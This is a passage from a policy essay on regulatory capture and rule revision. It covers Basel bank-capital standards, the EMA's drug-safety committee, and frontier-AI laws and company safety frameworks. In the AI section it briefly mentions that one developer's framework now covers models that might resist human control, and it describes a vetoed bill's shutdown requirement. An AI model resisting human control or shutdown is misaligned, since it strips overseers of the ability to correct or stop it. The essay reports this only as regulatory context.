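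The lower estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The error was worst at banks that were short of capital and on loans where a slightly lower estimate reduced required capital the most.

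The banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates, since an existing loan's estimate did not change significantly when it moved to the new system. The understatement was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new incentives made the models themselves less reliable. The reform benefited the large banks that could afford the models, which increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed on the standard weights.

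American data allow a similar comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined such loans at 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. The gap in the estimated chance of default was as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The pattern held after accounting for lasting differences between banks, such as general optimism. However, some of the banks were still in a trial run, in which their estimates did not yet determine their required capital, so their motive is less clear.

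Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found less evidence that banks' risk estimates differed systematically. Nine large American banks gave widely varying estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 major banks, 32 of which also supplied figures for a benchmarking exercise. Most of the variation in risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned, as the Committee had intended. The banks ranked borrowers in much the same order but differed in how risky they judged those borrowers to be. For some outliers, these differences in judgement could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent down to 8 or up to 12.

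Comparing banks' estimates with one another cannot reveal an error all the banks share. If every bank halved its estimates, the estimates would agree as closely as before. The German study is more worrying because it also compared estimates with actual defaults.

A bank can exploit a rule by underestimating risk without having influenced the people who wrote the rule, so the loan studies do not prove that banks captured the Basel Committee. They do strengthen Lall's case that the decision to accept internal models moved policy away from the public interest, and they give some idea of the harm.

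### The evidence on PRAC

PRAC's critics often start with its funding. Company fees supply about nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget, and part of that money goes to national agencies for their experts' work on assessments. Companies cannot withhold these fees, but an agency paid mostly by one industry may come to think of companies as its customers. The fees give PRAC's officials a reason to care about the industry's goodwill, but they are not evidence that officials have changed a decision in order to keep it.

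EMA's conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with individuals. EMA publishes its committee members' yearly declarations of interests. Nobody who works for a drug company or owns shares in one can sit on PRAC. Former employees and consultants face restrictions that usually last three years, and a person who led the development of a medicine may never assess it. These rules can keep out someone with a financial stake, but they do little about experts who have come to share the industry's outlook through years of working with it.

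In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against EMA's handling of such a conflict. The case concerned CHMP rather than PRAC. The French company D & A Pharma had applied to sell a medicine for alcohol dependence, and a member of an expert group that CHMP consulted had ties to a rival product. The court held that the procedure had not guaranteed impartiality and annulled the European Commission's refusal to authorise the medicine.

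The ruling shows that EMA's safeguards can fail and that a court can correct the failure. But it doesn't fit the usual account of capture well, because a drug company brought the complaint and the suspected bias was against that company. An expert with industry ties may favour one company and harm another, which is closer to Stigler's worry about shutting out rivals.

The best-known complaint about PRAC concerns vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. In 2015 Denmark prompted PRAC to review whether the vaccines might cause two rare syndromes, one involving chronic pain and the other a racing heart on standing up. PRAC concluded that the evidence did not support a link. Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre complained that EMA had relied on the manufacturers to search their own databases, had kept experts' disagreements secret and had mishandled conflicts of interest.

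In October 2017, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found no maladministration by EMA but suggested that it be more open about the documents it held. Her inquiry concerned EMA's procedure and could not settle the medical question. Later studies of large populations have generally supported PRAC's conclusion.

The starch infusions are a more plausible case of capture. PRAC called for a suspension, then settled for restrictions after manufacturers asked it to reconsider. But it also received new evidence between the request and the final decision, and nobody has shown that the request, rather than the evidence, changed the outcome.

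Researchers have nothing for PRAC like the leaked Basel positions. A useful study would test whether members vote differently when the manufacturer is based in their country, or whether PRAC treats large companies more gently than small ones when the evidence is equally strong. Without such studies, the lack of proven capture is only mildly reassuring. PRAC's many new warnings do not rule out capture either, since a warning in a leaflet may reduce a company's sales only slightly and can help protect it from lawsuits.

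### Lobbying the legislature

The case for fixed statutes depends on legislatures resisting industry better than committees do. California's experience offers little support for that assumption. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and a much weaker bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

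| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Revision | State agency updates definitions and audit rules every year, with a nine-member board's approval | State department recommends new definitions to the legislature |
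| Penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the computing cost of training for a first serious violation | Up to $1 million |

The industry also weakened both bills before they reached the governor. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a new state agency for frontier models. The legislature removed that provision in August 2024, in amendments that drew on proposals from Anthropic. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but the final text did not.

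Capture is plausible here but unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The companies acted openly, and policy moved in the direction they wanted. But some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom's own objections were that the bill covered only the largest models and did not consider whether a model was used in risky settings. The expert report he then commissioned favoured transparency as a starting point, and SB 53 largely followed it.

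New York repeated the pattern. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition, cut the penalties by 90 percent and brought the text close to California's. The deal weakened the law, as some companies had wanted, but it also added the AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which may later ask more of them.

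The industry also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups, mostly for state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

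The companies are thus spending against each other, and Young's research suggests that such divisions reduce an industry's influence. But a political committee can influence legislators without winning every race it enters, because they will notice what happened to a colleague who sponsored a safety bill. Members of an appointed committee never face an election, so this kind of pressure can reach them only through the politicians who appoint them and approve their budget.

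Lobbying a legislature leaves better records than lobbying a standing body. Anyone can compare two versions of SB 1047 and see what legislators removed, whereas researchers needed a leak to learn how the Basel Committee's members had negotiated. But a fixed statute preserves whatever the industry won during drafting, while a committee that weakens a rule under industry pressure at one review can strengthen it at the next, as the Basel Committee did with the leverage ratio.

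### Companies that revise their own duties

Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, developers write and revise their own safety frameworks, so there is no public body in that role for the industry to capture. If companies weakened their frameworks at every opportunity, that would suggest what a thoroughly captured committee might do.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework to let it relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. But it promised to first check that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said its usage rules would cover it instead.

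In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to Claude Opus 4 to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a more important commitment, to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version added regular public risk reports and some outside review. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

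*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

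Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Many frameworks said only that the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the harsher claim that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for federal standards, and it gives no details of the cases with that claim.

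Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards to match a less careful competitor's could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 5 out of 10, and each company may match the lowest. The first two can then drop to 5. If the third later drops to 3, the other two can do the same, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the existing danger.

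A company that keeps a costly safeguard may lose customers to one that does not. A committee has less reason to drop the safeguard because of competition, since it can require every company in its jurisdiction to keep it. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its commitment, and that reason is also an argument for letting someone other than the company set the requirement.

The EU's AI Office has begun to limit these clauses. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the Office discussed them in July 2026 with the companies that had signed the Code of Practice, and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office will have to decide what counts as exceptional, and the companies that want to use the clauses will be present when it decides.

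## Whether repeated revision makes the rules better

A committee can replace one poor rule with another even if no company has captured it. Suppose an AI safety committee replaces a test that gives a model one attempt per question with one that gives it 50. If it did so because models had passed the old test and then shown dangerous abilities in use, it has corrected a known error. It still has to check whether fewer dangerous models pass the new test to learn whether the correction worked. McCray, Oye and Petersen found that American regulators seldom plan for this kind of check. The Basel Committee and PRAC have both tried it.

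### What 2008 exposed in the Basel rules

The financial crisis showed that the top category of bank capital included instruments that could not absorb losses while a bank was still operating, according to the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022). Basel III therefore created a narrower category, common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. It also raised the amount of capital that banks need.

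Risk weights had failed too, because a bank could grow enormously by buying assets that the rules treated as safe. The leverage ratio limits this by ignoring risk weights:

> leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ total exposures ≥ 3 per cent

Tier 1 capital is CET1 plus certain other instruments that absorb losses. For a bank with 1,000 of assets at an average risk weight of 20 per cent, the basic risk-weighted rule requires tier 1 capital of 6 per cent of 200, or 12. The leverage ratio requires 3 per cent of 1,000, or 30, so the bank must still hold 30 even if the risk weights are badly wrong. The 72.5 per cent floor under internal-model results similarly limits the effect of errors when banks calculate their own risk weights, which German banks had set too low.

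The Committee also added two rules about cash, because banks with enough capital on paper had run out of money to repay lenders. The *liquidity coverage ratio* (LCR) requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the net amount of cash the rules assume it would lose in a 30-day crisis. The *net stable funding ratio* applies a similar idea over a year, comparing a bank's long-term assets with funding that is unlikely to disappear.

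Each repair addressed an error that the crisis had made obvious. The Committee took until 2022 to publish a full assessment of whether the repairs worked.

### The Committee's evaluation of its own work

The evaluation used data from 377 banks in 26 jurisdictions, mostly from 2011 to 2019. Between 2011 and 2021, the average CET1 ratio rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 per cent, and the average leverage ratio rose from about 3.5 per cent to about 6.5 per cent.

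Banks might have rebuilt their capital after the crash without any new rules. To allow for this, the Committee compared banks that had low ratios when their governments announced the reforms with banks that already had high ones, on the reasoning that the reforms would push the weaker banks harder. In simplified form, its model was

> ratio = bank's usual level + general trend + economic conditions − β × starting ratio

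where β measures how much more the weaker banks improved. Five years after the announcement, β for the CET1 ratio was 0.18. A bank that started at 5 per cent would therefore have gained about 0.7 percentage points more than one that started at 9 per cent.

That is a small part of an average rise of six points. The model counts any improvement shared by all the banks as part of the general trend, so it can't be used to measure how much of that trend the reforms caused. Weak banks also had good reasons to catch up apart from the reforms. A supplementary comparison in Japan helps with this problem, because Basel III applied there only to internationally active banks. Those banks raised their CET1 ratios more than other banks did.

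Investors seem to think the reforms made banks safer. The yearly cost of insuring a bank's debt against default fell more if the bank had started with a lower CET1 ratio, by an extra 0.07 percentage points over five years for each point lower. The Committee found no comparable effect for the leverage ratio or the two liquidity rules, and one of its other measures of default risk barely changed with any of the reforms. Banks' funding became cheaper, and total lending grew in most jurisdictions, although weaker banks may have lent a little less.

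These results are respectable but have a serious limitation. The economy was mostly calm and interest rates were low between 2011 and 2019, so the evaluation mainly measured how much protection banks had acquired and hardly tested that protection. It also left out the 72.5 per cent floor because the Basel Committee evaluates only standards that its members have already implemented. This policy is sensible, but it means a standard can be more than ten years old before anyone knows whether it works. The evaluators also came from the institutions that had written the rules, although the Committee published several inconclusive or unflattering results.

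### A rulebook that keeps growing

Revising rules tends to make them longer. In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England counted 30 pages in the first Basel accord, 347 in Basel II and 616 in Basel III. The 616 pages are everything a banker had to read by 2012, including the Basel II text and the 2009 changes, so Basel III itself added only some of them.

Their main complaint was that complex models can predict badly. A large bank's internal models could contain millions of estimated numbers, most of them based on a few decades of data or less. A model with that many adjustable numbers can fit the past closely, including its accidents, and then do badly in the next crisis. A simple rule leaves out much of the available information but is less likely to fail in this way.

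They tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which later failed or needed a rescue. Risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly between the failures and the survivors, but leverage ratios (capital divided by assets) differed by 1.2 percentage points on average. The risk-weighted ratio, which regulators had spent 20 years refining, was therefore a worse warning of failure than the leverage ratio.

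The result reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks. There, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not reliably predict it. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex rules may work better for simple banks. Another possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio and had learned to satisfy it while taking more risk.

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) reply that several simple measures can be better than one. Sujit Kapadia, whose early research with Gerd Gigerenzer had supplied the comparison of large banks, was one of them. They looked for combinations of thresholds that would have picked out the banks that later failed, using 2006 data on 76 large banks. To catch up to 80 per cent of the failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as three measures together. Above that, the combination raised fewer false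 alarms. It also needed gentler thresholds:

| To catch 85 per cent of failures | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Stable funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measure used alone | 5.00% | 9.04% | 109% |
| All three used together | 4.15% | 5.52% | 76% |

In North America, where regulators had enforced a leverage ratio before the crisis, it was a worse predictor than the risk-weighted ratio. In the rest of the world, where regulators had enforced only the risk-weighted ratio, the leverage ratio was the better predictor. Buckmann and colleagues note that this fits Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people have to meet it, though other differences between the regions could explain the result. If Goodhart's law is the explanation, a committee has to keep checking even a successful rule, because it may become less effective over time.

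Their findings justify a handful of ratios but not everything in the Basel III text, which Brookes, Everitt and Vo (2022) found is more than twice as long as that of Basel II. They also mapped the cross-references and found that the average rule in Basel III refers to fewer other rules than one in Basel II, and that changing it has smaller knock-on effects. That would make later repairs easier, although the comparison is rough because they counted paragraphs in one text and smaller subsections in the other.

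The Basel Committee took the criticism seriously but did not act on it quickly. It set up a task force on simplicity in June 2012. In *The regulatory framework* (2013), it published the task force's ideas for comment and stressed that it had not decided to pursue any of them. Its 2022 evaluation confirmed that the rules had become more complex but did not assess whether simpler ones could have protected banks just as well, which is arguably the most useful question a review could have asked.

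Statutes also grow longer. Haldane and Madouros counted 37 pages in the Glass-Steagall Act, the main US banking law of the Depression, and 848 in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, not counting the hundreds of agency rules it required. A legislature that revises its own rules would probably have the same problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 the repaired rules faced their first severe test, and several banks failed. Silicon Valley Bank, in California, held the deposits of technology companies and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after.

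Silicon Valley Bank didn't have to meet much of Basel III, so its collapse doesn't show that Basel III failed. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could have kept the rules for banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of them. As a result, neither of Basel III's liquidity ratios applied to the bank.

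The Federal Reserve later calculated that, under the old rules, the bank's LCR would have been about 91 per cent in December 2022 and 83 per cent in February 2023, below the required 100. The bank would also have had to subtract $1.9 billion of bond losses from its capital, cutting its CET1 ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent. The exemption therefore removed two warnings. The bank might have behaved differently if it had expected to publish these figures.

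Supervisors had other warnings but did too little about them. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings of problems at the bank since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022.

Even full Basel III would have left large gaps. To reach an LCR of 100 per cent in February 2023, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets, a third of what customers withdrew in one day. The bank also had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it had said it would hold until they matured, nearly as much as all its shareholders' equity. Neither the old American rules nor the Basel standard counted those losses against capital. The bank would also have passed the net stable funding ratio.

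| Where the fault lay | What went wrong | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| American exemptions | No LCR; some bond losses left out of capital | Congress and the Federal Reserve |
| Supervision | Dozens of known problems left open | The Federal Reserve |
| The Basel standard | Assumed withdrawals far too slow; losses on bonds held to maturity ignored | The Basel Committee |

The distinctions are not entirely clear-cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that many American banks could leave certain bond losses out of their capital even before the 2018 law. Silicon Valley Bank, however, would have lost that option under the older thresholds because of its foreign business.

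Credit Suisse, which collapsed in the same month, is a better test of the standard because the bank had to meet it. It consistently reported a stable funding ratio above 100 per cent before it failed, according to *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026) from FSI, the training institute of the Bank for International Settlements. Withdrawals from the failed banks far exceeded the rates the liquidity rules assume.

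The Basel Committee (2023) published its analysis within seven months but said that it did not signal planned changes to the standards. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes G20 progress report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2024) reports that the Committee published new estimates a year later of how fast customers had withdrawn their money. In March 2026 the FSI still listed the withdrawal rates assumed in the standards among the open questions, so after three years the Committee had measured the error but not decided whether to correct it. It may be right to hesitate, since a rule strict enough for the fastest run in history could prevent banks from lending.

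### Do PRAC's warnings change what doctors do?

In January 2016, less than four years after it first met, PRAC adopted a strategy for measuring the impact of its decisions. Researchers were already studying some of those decisions with a design called an *interrupted time series*. They plot monthly prescriptions, extend the trend from before a new warning past the warning's date, and compare that projection with the actual prescriptions.

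Suppose doctors write 1,000 prescriptions for a medicine in the month of a warning about it, and the number was already falling by 10 a month. On that trend, they would write 880 a year later. If they actually write 800, the warning accounts for at most 80 fewer prescriptions, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would put its effect at 200. The design can still mislead if something else happened at the same time, such as a newspaper scandal or the launch of a rival medicine.

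Morales and colleagues (2020) used it to study diclofenac, a common painkiller. In 2013 PRAC concluded that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and recommended that people with serious heart disease not take it. The rate at which patients started diclofenac fell immediately by 0.67 percentage points in Scotland, 0.42 in the Netherlands and 0.09 in England. Existing users were no more likely to stop than before. A warning may reach doctors more easily when they are choosing a new treatment than when they are renewing an old prescription.

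Fewer prescriptions don't guarantee less harm, because patients may switch to something just as dangerous. Goedecke and colleagues (2018) reviewed about 150 studies of regulatory action on medicines and found that most measured prescribing, while far fewer measured patients' health.

One of the clearest results on health predates PRAC. In 2005 the British regulator announced the gradual withdrawal of co-proxamol, a painkiller often involved in fatal overdoses. Hawton and colleagues (2009) found that prescriptions for the drug in England and Wales fell by 59 per cent over the next three years. They estimated 349 fewer deaths from co-proxamol poisoning and found little sign of an offsetting rise in deaths from other painkillers. Co-proxamol deaths were unusually easy to count because death certificates named the drug.

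### Valproate

Valproate treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder effectively, but it can badly harm a child if the mother takes it during pregnancy. About 10 per cent of exposed babies have a major malformation, compared with 2 or 3 per cent normally. Between 30 and 40 per cent of exposed children have developmental problems.

In October 2014 PRAC recommended that doctors stop prescribing valproate to girls and women who could become pregnant unless other treatments had failed. Doctors and patients were to receive booklets explaining the risk, and the measure relied on them reading and following the advice. But in a 2017 survey by British epilepsy charities, more than two-thirds of the women taking valproate had not received the new materials, and nearly one in five did not know any of the risks.

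France asked for another review in March 2017. Its authorities had used health insurance records to track prescriptions, and a French study published that April estimated that valproate had caused between 2,150 and 4,100 major malformations in the country since 1967. That September, PRAC held EMA's first public hearing, where families described what had happened to them.

The 2018 restrictions changed what doctors had to do as well as what they had to say. They banned valproate during pregnancy for bipolar disorder, and for epilepsy unless no other treatment worked. Any woman taking valproate who could become pregnant had to join a pregnancy prevention programme with effective contraception, pregnancy tests, a yearly specialist review and a signed form acknowledging the risk.

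EMA then paid for a study of the new restrictions' effects. Abtahi and colleagues (2023) examined records of women aged 12 to 55 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and the Italian region of Tuscany from 2010 to 2020. After the restrictions, valproate use fell by about 11 per cent in Spain, 8 per cent in Tuscany and 6 per cent in Britain. The number of women starting the drug did not fall faster than before. Fewer than a quarter of prescriptions went to women with a record of contraception in the previous three months, although the databases would not record condoms and some other methods.

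Pregnancies during valproate treatment became rarer in Spain, Tuscany and the Netherlands. They became more common in the British records, but a registry covering all of England showed a steep fall. There were so few pregnancies that the result depended on which database was used. None of these figures include women whose seizures got worse after they stopped taking valproate, and a full assessment of the policy would have to count them.

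The 2018 review also required companies to study children whose fathers had taken valproate, a question PRAC had not faced in 2014. In the resulting data from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, about five in 100 of these children had developmental disorders, compared with about three in 100 when the father had taken either of two other epilepsy drugs. In January 2024 PRAC recommended precautions for men. A later Danish study found no such increase, so the precautions may also need revising.

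### Starch infusions

Hospitals used hydroxyethyl starch infusions to restore patients' blood volume. In the 2012 trial that started PRAC's inquiry, 51 per cent of patients with severe sepsis who were given starch died within 90 days, compared with 43 per cent of those given an ordinary salt solution. PRAC first called for starch to be suspended, then called for restrictions instead. From the end of 2013, doctors were to use starch only for sudden blood loss when other fluids were not enough, and never for patients who were critically ill or had sepsis, burns or kidney damage.

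The authorities also required the manufacturers to find out whether doctors obeyed the restrictions. The results, which came in 2017, showed that doctors were still giving starch to patients the restrictions excluded. About 9 per cent of the patients receiving it were critically ill, between 5 and 8 per cent had damaged kidneys, and 3 or 4 per cent had sepsis. At 3 per cent, about 3,000 of every 100,000 people treated with starch would have sepsis. If the trial's result applied to all of them, about 240 would die who would otherwise have lived.

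Sweden asked for an urgent review, and in January 2018 PRAC recommended suspension again. A majority of national authorities agreed. The European Commission then asked whether some patients would be left without a good treatment and whether tougher restrictions might work. PRAC stood by its recommendation, but the national authorities changed their position and kept the infusions on the market for hospitals whose staff had completed special training. They also put warnings on the packaging and ordered one more study.

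That study found that doctors were still giving starch to patients who should not have had it. In February 2022 PRAC recommended suspension for the third time, and in May the Commission ordered it but let countries delay for up to 18 months if they needed to.

This is the best example of learning in PRAC's record, but it also shows that PRAC was too slow. The 2013 decision depended on a prediction that doctors would follow the restrictions. Regulators found out that the prediction was wrong because someone had ordered a test of it. They then spent more than four years on a stricter version of the same idea, while some of the patients most at risk kept receiving the infusions.

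### From a result to a new decision

PRAC now has a regular way of choosing which decisions to examine. A group of its members proposes topics, giving priority to measures that affect many patients or address severe harm. EMA can commission academic researchers to examine a measure and report their results to the full committee. The committee can then leave the measure alone, tighten it, improve how it reaches doctors, or change its guidance on designing future measures.

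In 2019 the EU restricted fluoroquinolone antibiotics because they can cause lasting damage to tendons and nerves. An EMA-funded study of records from six countries suggested that prescribing had changed only a little. EMA responded modestly, writing to doctors in May 2023 to remind them of the restrictions. This is a weak remedy for doctors who have already ignored a warning, but PRAC doesn't control what they prescribe.

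Data on outcomes is the most basic of four things that separate the cases where revision improved the rules from those where it stalled. Regulators could see how hospitals were using starch, whereas the Basel Committee had to wait for a bank run to learn whether its assumptions about withdrawals were realistic.

Someone must also be scheduled to review the data. The starch decision of 2013 came with an order for follow-up studies, so the results arrived without a scandal to prompt them. American officials had no scheduled review that would have made them check whether the exemptions of 2018 and 2019 were wise before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

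The people who review a decision need the authority to reverse it, or at least quick access to someone who has that authority. PRAC had concluded by January 2018 that the starch restrictions had failed, but other institutions made the final decision. The Basel Committee had no power to remove an American exemption.

Review also tends to work better when the person who requests it didn't make the original decision. France reopened the valproate case and Sweden the starch case, each using a right that EU law gives to every member state. Both countries have members on PRAC, so they were not complete outsiders, but a single government could force the whole committee to reconsider. Nobody had that role in the Basel Committee's evaluation, which may be why it did not cover whether simpler rules would have been enough.

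These conditions are a reasonable guess about what matters, but they come from a handful of well-documented cases and are unproven. They don't require a committee, since a legislature could also meet all four.

### Do sunset clauses make legislatures learn?

A sunset clause appears to offer much of this already. It sets a date for review, and the legislature can let the law expire. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years 36 states had laws that would abolish agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Kearney (1990) found that about a third of those states had since repealed or suspended the laws, largely because the reviews took so much time and closed so few important agencies. The reviews more often changed how agencies worked than closed them.

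Texas kept its system and gave it better resources. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own permanent staff, reviews most state agencies about every 12 years. The legislature adopts most of its recommendations. The staff don't run the agencies they study, and they later check whether each agency has made the changes. This process is more like PRAC's follow-up than an ordinary sunset clause, and a standing body carries it out.

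Even in Texas, legislators can use the renewal deadline as leverage. In 2017 the state's medical board faced abolition because a bill to renew it had stalled in a fight over unrelated laws, not over the board's performance. The governor had to call a special session to save it.

Without a serious review, legislators can renew a rule out of habit. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it 16 times, and made it permanent in 2015. Economists did study the credit, but its expiry dates arrived whether or not there was anything new to learn, and each one gave companies another reason to lobby.

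Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and renewed the other two temporarily. One of those two allowed the government to demand business records, and officials were secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Congress renewed that power again in 2010 and 2011, when most of the public and many legislators did not know how officials were using it.

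That changed after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. An independent federal board examined the programme and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection when the power came up for renewal in 2015. The sunset clause mattered because the power lapsed on 1 June and its supporters needed a new law to restore any of it. But it had produced nothing useful at the earlier renewals, when Congress had neither the facts nor an outsider to examine them.

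A legislature can order research in advance, though it may not get an answer in time. When Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines in 1994, it set a ten-year limit and required a study of the ban's effects. The ban exempted the millions of magazines that people already owned, so supplies ran down slowly. In 2004 Christopher Koper, who led the later research for the Justice Department, concluded that it was still too early to judge definitively how the ban had affected gun crime. The ban expired that September without the House of Representatives voting on renewal.

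## Who can overrule, ignore or abolish a standing body

PRAC knew by January 2018 that its restrictions on starch infusions had failed, but the institutions with the power to suspend the infusions waited four more years. The Basel Committee also depends on others to turn its decisions into law. Supporters of statutes see this dependence as the standing body's greatest weakness, since a statutory duty binds companies without anyone else's agreement.

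### Basel III in three jurisdictions

When the Basel Committee completed Basel III in December 2017, its members promised to have the last part in force by January 2022. Early in the pandemic they moved the date to January 2023, which the European Union, Britain and the United States all missed.

| | Lending and most other rules | Rules on trading losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's date | January 2023 | January 2023 |
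| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, with internal models a year later |
| United States | Final vote expected in December 2026 | Same |

The American banking agencies said in their July 2023 proposal how they would change capital requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the resulting increase at 9 per cent for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The banks fought the proposal in public with television adverts during American football games, and the law firm Debevoise (2026) describes a "significant backlash". In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would have roughly halved the increase for the largest banks, but the agencies never formally proposed it.

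In March 2026, the agencies, led by President Trump's appointees, replaced the 2023 proposal. The new proposal raised the main size threshold from $100 billion to $700 billion, according to another law firm, Simpson Thacher (2026). For the largest banks, the new proposal alone would raise required capital by 1.6 per cent, but the Congressional Research Service calculates that the net effect with other recent changes would be a 6 per cent cut. On these figures, a bank that had to hold $100 billion of capital would need about $94 billion, compared with about $109 billion under the 2023 proposal.

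The 2023 proposal would have covered a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion in assets, but the new one would not. The agencies did apply one lesson from the bank's failure in a companion proposal, which would make banks of that size subtract from their capital most losses on bonds they hold for possible sale.

*Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who now leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, says the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. That would be mid-2027, nine and a half years after the Committee agreed on the text.

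The American delay led to delays in Britain and the EU. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority moved its starting date three times. In January 2025 it postponed the package by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about the American timetable. The EU went ahead with the lending rules in January 2025, but the European Commission twice postponed the rules on trading losses because European banks would have faced them before their American competitors did. This split makes commercial sense because a bank can easily book a bond trade in New York instead of Paris, but can't do the same with a loan to a bakery in Lyon.

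Governments can each act sensibly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose the rules are worth 5 to every country that adopts them, but a country that adopts them before the United States loses 8 in business. Every country gains if all adopt together, but each does better to wait as long as the United States waits. This happens only when the country holding out is large, and a delay in a small banking centre would not have changed any other country's plans.

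Governments can also adopt a standard and soften it. The Committee's 72.5 per cent floor would raise the capital for the unrated company loan in the earlier example from 3.2 to 5.8. Until the end of 2032, however, the EU lets banks calculate the floor with a standard weight of 65 per cent, instead of 100, for unrated companies that they consider unlikely to default. The capital for the loan is then

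> 100 × 65% × 72.5% × 8% ≈ 3.8

Most of the increase disappears. The Basel Committee can object through its peer reviews, but these have not been much of a deterrent. In 2014 reviewers gave the EU's version of the earlier Basel III capital rules the second-worst of four grades, partly because it set lower requirements for loans to small companies. The EU kept those lower requirements, including when it adopted the final package.

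A standing body without legal power seems able to coordinate governments that already want to act, but can do little with those that don't. All the Committee's members adopted the higher capital minimum of 2010, when the crash was recent and governments wanted tougher rules. The 2017 text reached national legislatures and agencies after that demand had faded.

### PRAC's advice usually survives

The European Commission or the national authorities take the binding decisions, and they, or the CHMP before them, can change what PRAC recommended. Such changes appear to be uncommon, though nobody seems to publish a regular count. The starch case is one of the few well-known examples.

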